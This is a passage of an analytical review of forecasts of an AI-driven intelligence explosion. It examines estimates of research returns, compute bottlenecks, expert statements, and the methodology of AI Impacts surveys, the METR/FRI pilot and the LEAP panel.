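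Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. In this calculation, software first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. The first doubling may be faster, since Eth and Davidson guess that the first fully automated workforce could already double software every month or two.

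The 76% is based on a formula in which the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is the quality of the software, λ is how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up when λ is larger than β, which is the same as r, or λ divided by β, being above 1. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01.

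Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. One possible explanation is that the researchers also had more chips every year, and the method credits the researchers with some of the progress that came from the chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error would make estimates of r too high. Ho and Whitfill call the data and models used so far flawed.

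### Scarce chips and slow training

Interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues also mentioned compute more often than any other constraint, in 11 of 25 interviews. All the AI systems a company uses as researchers have to share its chips, no matter how many it runs.

One reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm needs half the compute for the same result, they can run twice as many. But this only helps if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose a useful experiment has to be at least one hundredth as big as a company's largest training run. If better algorithms let the company train a model that would once have taken twice the compute, its experiments have to double in size too, which cancels the saving. Whitfill and Wu examined this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Nobody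 has shown whether experiments have to grow in this way. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict what will work on large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But one researcher interviewed for Forethought noted that some techniques only work on large models. For instance, training on human feedback improves GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by avoiding bugs and stopping failed runs early, or work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools around a finished model.

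Training time is a separate constraint. If each generation of AI takes three months to train before it can design the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable they are. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. Companies can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This is plausible, but it assumes that training can keep getting shorter while models keep getting better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far that can go.

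### What experts have signed and written together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable AI models signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By August the number of signatories had reached 1,224, according to Field, and Anthropic and OpenAI had formally endorsed the statement.

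The signers say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They see a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development if necessary. The statement gives no probability, date or rate of progress. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance could sign it as readily as someone who gives it 95%, because even a 5% chance may well justify developing such tools.

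Some signers added comments, which confirm that they had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish that companies might need to coordinate. The number of signers is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the forecast, disliked the request to the government, or never heard of the statement.

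Two months later, Chan and colleagues made a more detailed case. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several economists and policy researchers, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are fairly confident about automation, writing that AI is on track to do most AI R&D within a few years and possibly all of it. They say only that an explosion could happen and that the preliminary evidence is consistent with it. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one but are probably getting close.

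The paper gives no probability of an explosion. It also leaves open how large a speed-up would be, how long it would last, which tasks will resist automation, and how much those tasks would slow the rest. The authors rely on a theoretical result that fast enough automation could overcome the effect of hard-to-automate tasks. That result comes from a model where AI improves hardware as well as software, so it gives weaker support for an explosion driven by software alone.

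Some of the same people were involved in several of these documents, which partly explains why the documents agree. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Meta's Dawn Song each signed the statement and co-wrote the paper. Davidson worked on the 2024 interviews, the analysis of r and the September paper. The statement and the paper also predate November 2026, when several individual experts revised their forecasts.

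### What company researchers know and what they stand to gain

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided. Several thought it needed a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

Company researchers work with models before release, so they know things that academics don't. One participant who used to work at a leading company described watching arguments against rapid progress fail one after another over several years. Such experience is most useful for judging how soon AI will take over particular research tasks, and less useful for judging what happens after full automation, which nobody has experienced. The companies also have data that would help to estimate r, such as how they divide research spending between people,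 experiments and AI labour, but a researcher who works on one part of a model may never see it.

They also have more at stake. Companies need investors, and the prospect of AI that builds better AI helps attract them. A startup founder in the study said the leading companies must raise another $20 billion every year. The July statement only partly fits this explanation. Asking the government for tools to slow one's own industry is an unlikely way to promote it, but warning that a product may become too powerful to control also advertises its power.

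Academics also have incentives that may lead some of them to keep quiet about expectations they share with people in the companies. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics could lose their funding for it.

Some of the divide may also have existed before anyone saw an internal model. Several participants pointed out that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a company trying to build it. If so, the agreement inside the companies partly reflects who applied. Interviewing the same researchers before and after they join would help separate what they learn there from what they already believed. Former employees offer a rougher test, because they have seen the inside of a company and no longer draw a salary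 from it. The four in this study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the matter, and former employees may still own shares.

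## Surveying thousands of researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running attempt to find out what the wider field expects. AI Impacts has run it four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the 2024 results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

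Between 2016 and 2023, respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 14 years earlier, but hardly changed their views on what would follow, including an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

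For an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in less than 30 years. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2022. They reworded many questions from the 2016 survey in the AI Impacts series and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) advises against comparing most of their answers with those from the rest of the series.

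### Who answers, and which questions they see

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sought responses from everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, or 92%. In a short pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and no payment to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Some 1,607 of the emails failed to arrive. Of the 18,459 people left, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

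The survey software gives each respondent only a random selection of the questions and, for some questions, one of several wordings. This keeps the survey short and also tests how wording affects the answers. Because the wordings are assigned at random, a large difference between two groups' answers almost certainly comes from the wording and not from the people. But each question gets far fewer answers than the total number of respondents suggests. In 2023, the three questions about an intelligence explosion received 299, 298 and 282 answers.

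The 2022 round was smaller. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors, from NeurIPS and ICML only, and 17% replied. People who had taken part in 2016 or in the 2019 survey got their old questions again, so the team could track the same researchers over time. But the published headline comparisons are between different groups of people, and the 2023 group came from six venues instead of two. Part of any change in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 may therefore come from the change in who answered.

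### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

Each respondent who reached this topic got one of three questions. One group read AI Impacts' argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then chose one of five ranges for the probability that the argument was "broadly correct".

A second group assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that it would dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty years of that point. A third group made the same assumption and estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" over the same periods, which included machines that were only vastly cheaper than people.

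| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argument broadly correct (share of respondents)** | | | |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| **Tenfold or similar speed-up (median chance)** | | | |
| Within two years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
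| Within thirty years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Machines vastly better than humans (median chance)** | | | |
| Within two years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within thirty years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The answers barely changed in seven years, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Over the same years, the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047. Nearly all of that shift came between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' pages differ on the 2022 date, with some giving 2059 and others 2060.

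The medians may look stable partly because people favor round numbers, but the five bands, which don't depend on anyone typing a round number, also show little change. A commenter on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market about the next survey, noticed that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023 while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The commenter suspected that people type 5% to mean "small but not negligible". Medians of exactly 10%, 20% and 80% could hide real changes in the same way. For the bands, placing everyone at the middle of theirs (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) gives an average probability of 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

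The typical respondent thought a dramatic speed-up would probably follow HLMI within thirty years, but probably not within two. Quoting only the 80% makes researchers sound convinced of an explosion, but a tenfold speed-up that arrived 25 years after HLMI would give governments and companies decades to adapt.

Each of the three questions starts from an assumption, so even a rough date requires a second forecast. With a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of it, the chance of both by 2049 is at least 10%. (It would be higher if HLMI came well before 2047, leaving more time for the speed-up.) This calculation is not very reliable, because it combines answers from different people and assumes that the 20% applies whenever HLMI arrives, but 10% by 2049 still gives a very different impression from 80%.

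### How 29% becomes 53%

In 2023, 9% of the 299 respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument quite likely to be correct, 20% thought it likely, and 24% gave it about an even chance. So 53% gave the argument at least about an even chance, but only 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be correct.

Only 29% of researchers chose a band labelled "likely" or "quite likely", while 47% chose an "unlikely" band. The other 24% gave the argument between 41% and 60%, and some of them must have thought it slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A headline could claim a majority for either side by including this undecided group, with 53% on the "likely" side or 71% on the "unlikely" side. In each of the three rounds, more people chose the "unlikely" bands than the "likely" ones.

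In its 2022 summary, AI Impacts itself adds the middle group to the upper two, getting 54% for that year and 51% for 2016. It names all three groups and says that they correspond to a probability above 40%, so its statement is accurate. The error arises when someone repeats the number but leaves out the words "about even".

With 299 respondents, the 53% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the survey does not establish that a majority of such researchers would give the argument more than a 40% chance of being correct. The argument is also only that feedback *could* speed up progress tenfold once AI does nearly all research. One respondent might accept that as correct but expect something, such as a shortage of chips, to prevent the speedup. Another might expect the same obstacle but read "could" as "would" and reject the argument. AI Impacts gave both the same five options,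 so a difference in how they read the question would look like a disagreement about AI.

### Two dates for nearly the same machines

The 2047 date comes from the respondents who were asked about HLMI. AI Impacts asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Together, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116. In 2022, the corresponding dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation of labor.

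The two groups, drawn at random from the same researchers, put HLMI and full automation 69 years apart. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the 2023 results, also think that reaching HLMI would mean full automation had already happened or was close.

The questions also differed in small ways besides their definitions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all of them. The survey doesn't show which group thought more clearly. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may remind people of obstacles they would overlook when asked about "every task", which would be a reason to trust the later date. But it is equally possible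 that respondents pictured the occupation hardest to automate and forgot that machines would be getting better at everything else too.

How respondents are asked for a probability also affects their answers. For both milestones, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions). The other half estimated the chance that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations (fixed-year questions). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which had the following medians:

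| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probability** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Fixed year** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, 20 years away. Those asked to name a probability gave only a 30% chance by 2043 and reached 50% in 2063, after 40 years. The effects of question format and wording add up. Researchers who got the task wording and were asked for a year typically gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who got the occupation wording and were asked for a probability typically gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

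Respondents also give later dates for narrower milestones when they are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For retail sales, the typical respondent given fixed years put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%, while about 85% of those given fixed probabilities named an earlier year for a 50% chance.

HLMI and full automation include surgery, truck driving and everything else people do for money. AI could take over nearly all AI research years before it could do all of that, so neither 2047 nor 2116 is a forecast of when an intelligence explosion might begin.

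### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts takes two steps to combine 1,714 sets of answers about HLMI, some from each form of question, into a single date.

First it turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. It uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve's shape, and a computer adjusts them to fit the three points as closely as possible. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve can pass through the middle point and close to the other two, giving about 10%, 50% and 88%, so it changes this person's forecast very little.

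In the second step, AI Impacts averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is 2047, the year the averaged curve reaches 50%. No respondent needs to have named 2047, and most never answered a question about that year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two points but often can't match three. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. This happened because the fitting method minimised the squared gaps between probabilities, which counts a ten-point gap near 100% the same as one near 50%. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

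When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, the combined average changed surprisingly little.

The choice between the mean and the median matters much more. If three researchers give a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of reaching a milestone by 2040, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%, because the one high forecast pulls the mean up. If they give 100%, 95% and 30% for 2090, the mean is 75% and the median is 95%, because the one low forecast pulls the mean down. A median curve therefore tends to start lower than a mean curve and finish higher, and Adamczewski saw this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

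Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not give a useful forecast, because some respondents named very distant dates. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20 years.

### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the flexible curves and the median. It also merges the task and occupation answers with equal weight, on the grounds that the two questions are really about the same thing.

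| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations differs from AI Impacts' published 2116 because of small differences in method.)

The bottom row is an alternative to the others, not a correction of them. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of probabilities or of years. Merging the two questions produces a date in between that depends on how they are weighted, and it doesn't show which wording captured what researchers believe. These choices matter to a reader worried about early dates, because the chance of full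 automation reaches 20% in either 2031 or 2048 depending on them.

There is a practical argument for merging, however. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of the seven gave only the task date, and the other gave both. People who know the survey only at second hand have probably seen the task date, 2047, but not the occupation date, 2116.

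The most useful change, which Adamczewski is very confident about, is to show how widely the respondents differ. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Previous charts had drawn a narrow band around the average curve to show how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily have mistaken it for agreement among researchers. Some of the spread comes from differences in question wording, but even people who answered the identical question disagreed widely. Among those who gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%.

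### Criticisms and replies

Critics have focused on the survey's findings about human extinction, which made headlines in January 2024, but most of their objections also apply to the questions on an intelligence explosion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the 2023 survey speculative and possibly biased towards alarm. When Grace (2024), who leads AI Impacts, presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected to the 15% response rate. The reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

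The size of this problem depends on the views of researchers who didn't reply. Suppose that 29% of those who replied think the explosion argument is likely to be correct, as in 2023, but only 15% of those who didn't reply would agree. The true figure for the whole group would then be about 17%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both worried and optimistic researchers tend to take very powerful AI seriously, so if either group was more willing to respond, the 29% is more likely to be too high than too low.

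AI Impacts has some evidence that self-selection was limited. The $50 payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but 59% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 58% of all respondents. Their lower response rate therefore probably didn't distort the extinction results much. This doesn't rule out that people stayed away because of their opinions, and AI Impacts did not publish the same comparison for the intelligence explosion questions.

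A second objection is that few people answer any one question. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction, and that the medians were similar: 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is a good defence of the extinction result, but not of the intelligence explosion results, because each person answered only one of three questions on that topic and the three were about different things. About 300 people answered each question, which is enough to show that opinion is split but too few to detect a small change. The fall from 33% to 29% between 2022 and 2023 in the share calling the argument likely could be due to chance.

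Respondents also have little practice at forecasting. AI Impacts chooses people because they have published research, which shows that they can train and test models, but not that they can put sensible probabilities on events decades away. The 69-year gap between their forecasts for two nearly identical milestones suggests that many of them can't, or at least that they had no settled view before being asked. Grace and colleagues deserve credit for this evidence, since they designed the survey to reveal such effects. A survey with a single wording would have produced one date and looked more reliable than it was. Because the questions have stayed nearly identical across rounds, changes between rounds are more informative than any single date, as long as the respondents are similar.

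The last objection is that the survey data are old. AI Impacts published the 2023 results within three months but took much longer with the 2024 round. In late March 2026, the creator of the Manifold market was still extending its deadline to wait for those results. The delay matters a great deal for a question about AI speeding up AI research, because even the most recent respondents answered before Anthropic's code output began to climb in 2025. Their answers show what the field expected before that increase, but not how it has reacted since.

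### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a more recent survey of AI researchers. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

This differs greatly from a 2023 result, but the two would show a trend only if similar people had answered similar questions. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 people which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. AI Impacts offered no option to stop, and told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect every project equally. That assumption removes a common reason for opposing a slowdown, the fear that competitors would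 carry on.

Like the statement that company employees signed in July, support for a slowdown doesn't show how much anyone expects AI to speed up research.

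## Panels of experts and superforecasters

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the probability of a precisely defined acceleration in AI progress by a fixed date. They then asked how these forecasts would change if AI reached certain abilities. None of the AI Impacts surveys included a question like the first.

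All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI trends. Five also had research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in a relevant subject. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or done very well on the website Good Judgment Open.

### A threefold acceleration by 2029

The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had from 2018 to 2024. The table gives each group's median forecast, first with no assumption and then under three different assumptions.

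| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more sceptical |

Both groups doubted that the growth of physical computing power would speed up much. They thought the most likely source of rapid acceleration was post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training.

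If the whole two-year period has to end before 2029, it must begin by the start of January 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was about 2x, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. The estimate can't settle the pilot's question because it covers only one company and uses a different measure.

### How a conditional forecast locates a disagreement

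Two people who disagree about whether AI progress will triple in speed may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how much faster research would go with AI that capable. A conditional forecast, in which both assume that AI has reached a given ability, helps distinguish the two. If their answers converge, they mostly disagreed about whether AI would reach that ability. Any remaining disagreement is about what would happen next.

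In the pilot, the gap between the groups' forecasts fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5 when everyone assumed that AI beats humans at month-long projects. METR concluded that finding out whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. If learning that AI had the ability would raise one person's forecast of the acceleration from 8% to 18%, that person can't have given the ability more than a 44% chance beforehand (8 divided by 18), because the acceleration and the ability together can't be more likely than the acceleration alone. The typical superforecaster therefore seems to have thought that AI probably wouldn't beat people at month-long projects in time. This inference is rough because group medians don't have to follow the rules of probability that apply to one person's forecasts.

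The experts' half-point change is harder to interpret because the medians are consistent with two explanations. The experts may already have been, say, 95% sure that AI would manage such projects, so learning that it had would hardly change their forecasts. Or they may have given it a 50% chance but thought that it would make no difference to the pace of progress.

The same arithmetic helps explain why RE-Bench changed people's forecasts so little. A forecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will beat humans on RE-Bench can't go above 8.9% when it does. One participant considered superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another gave a high score at least even odds but suspected that it would partly reflect training aimed at the test. A third objected that RE-Bench leaves out novelty and open-ended planning, citing Owen's 2024 interviews with researchers.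 The pilot asked participants only to imagine success on RE-Bench, although failure would have been more informative to these people.

The groups disagreed again under the last assumption in the table, that experts agree AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. So the two groups may agree about the effects of AI that is good at research projects but disagree about the effects of AI that can do a researcher's whole job. The latter disagreement resembles the argument over whether scarce chips would hold back a huge automated workforce.

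A conditional forecast doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If crashes are more likely in worlds where the Democrats win, the victory may cause the crash, or a weak economy may make both more likely. Similarly, if AI beats researchers at month-long projects by 2027, companies have probably bought an enormous number of chips, which would raise effective compute even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because they can be checked only if the condition comes true. Alexander puts conditional questions first on a list of open problems for AI forecasting systems, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

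### Why the groups stayed apart on the consequences

The pilot also asked about four extreme events in society. METR chose events that would be hard to miss, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

This gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. They raised their forecasts by similar factors, but the superforecasters' initial forecasts were close to zero. If both groups had tripled their forecasts, for instance, someone at 0.3% would have moved to 0.9%, and someone at 18% to 54%.

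In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The gap therefore comes partly from different readings of the condition, which more careful wording might reduce, and partly from disagreement about how quickly the physical world can change.

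Energy consumption is an imperfect measure of social change, however. AI could put millions of people out of work without doubling the world's energy consumption in a year, so a forecast of 0.5% doesn't show that the superforecasters expected little social change.

### What eighteen answers can support

METR describes the results as suggestive and warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. For example, if the eight experts had answered 1%, 3%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their median would have been 20%. Replacing the one who said 15% with someone who said 30% would have raised the median to 27.5%.

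The eight experts weren't a random sample, since METR and the institute invited people with technical research experience or a history of forecasting AI progress. Even if they had been randomly drawn from a larger group of similar experts, there would be a 7% chance that the larger group's median lay outside the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer, which is 3% to 60% in the example. The difference between 20% and 8% could easily vanish in a bigger study. The difference between 18% and 0.5% is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared for all four events, though the same few people answered each time.

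### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, whereas the pilot's experts already worked on forecasting AI.

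Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's expert median therefore mostly reflects the views of informed outsiders, and is weak evidence of what people with access to unreleased models expect.

Panellists usually forecast a quantity, such as the capacity of the world's data centres in 2030, by giving a 25th percentile, a median (the central forecast) and a 75th percentile. The institute then takes the median of the panel's answers for each of these. "The median expert" can therefore be a different person on each question, and there may be no panellist who holds all the views reported under that name.

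The institute uses averages instead when people divide 100% among several options, because medians may not add up to 100%. If three panellists split 100% among three options as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every option is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. The averages are a third each.

Murphy and colleagues also found that, across LEAP's early questions, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The spread of central forecasts therefore leaves out about half of the variation. For example, if one expert expects a benchmark score of about 20 and another about 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, their uncertainty contributes a variance of 100. Their disagreement contributes another 100, because each central forecast is 10 points from the midpoint.

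Panellists also explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words, which the researchers analysed for the reasons behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. The institute uses some of this writing to design new questions. For instance, it asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and later asked them to predict what share of LEAP's experts would consider each common answer a serious limitation in 2030.

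### The 23% that was not a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle basic research tasks but rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The original report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, also described the 23% as a probability.

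The institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* how far the two numbers can differ. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what they have seen. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two possible results weighted by their probability, about 35%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the result she considers more likely.

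The calculation can also be reversed to infer a forecaster's probability from her answer. If she expects the panel to behave in this way and predicts that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", she gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance. If she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same prediction means she gives it a 23% chance.

Nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of it described the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading it. After the criticism, the institute corrected all three references in the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The text is now accurate, but the probabilities the experts would have given if asked are still unknown.

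The institute chose its wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, while votes can be counted. titotal accepts this and suggests asking for both kinds of forecast, so that readers learn what experts believe and researchers can still score them. The institute's Ezra Karger replied that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the other findings.

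Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. With no slower option, respondents might take it as the least that would happen. A co-author of the report replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both complaints suggest that the labels "slow" and "rapid" mean little without the descriptions.

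The scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030 but not what made it that capable, so the 23% wouldn't be a forecast of AI speeding up AI research even if it were measured correctly.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes a short LEAP summary on another topic. It says the institute's post on Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has a business interest in human superforecasters, but the advice to check the full question before quoting a number is sound.

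### Wave 4 and the signs of automated research

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the idea that AI could improve AI until capabilities grow explosively. Apart from a hard programming benchmark, the main questions were about companies and data centres, where signs of such a process might appear.

If AI took over most research and engineering, AI companies could grow without hiring, so their value per employee should rise steeply. The median expert expected it to rise from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year afterwards, which shows no acceleration. But company valuations also depend on investors' moods. The median expert gave a 25% chance that value per employee would be $13 million or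 less in 2026, and some panellists wrote that high valuations were a bubble.

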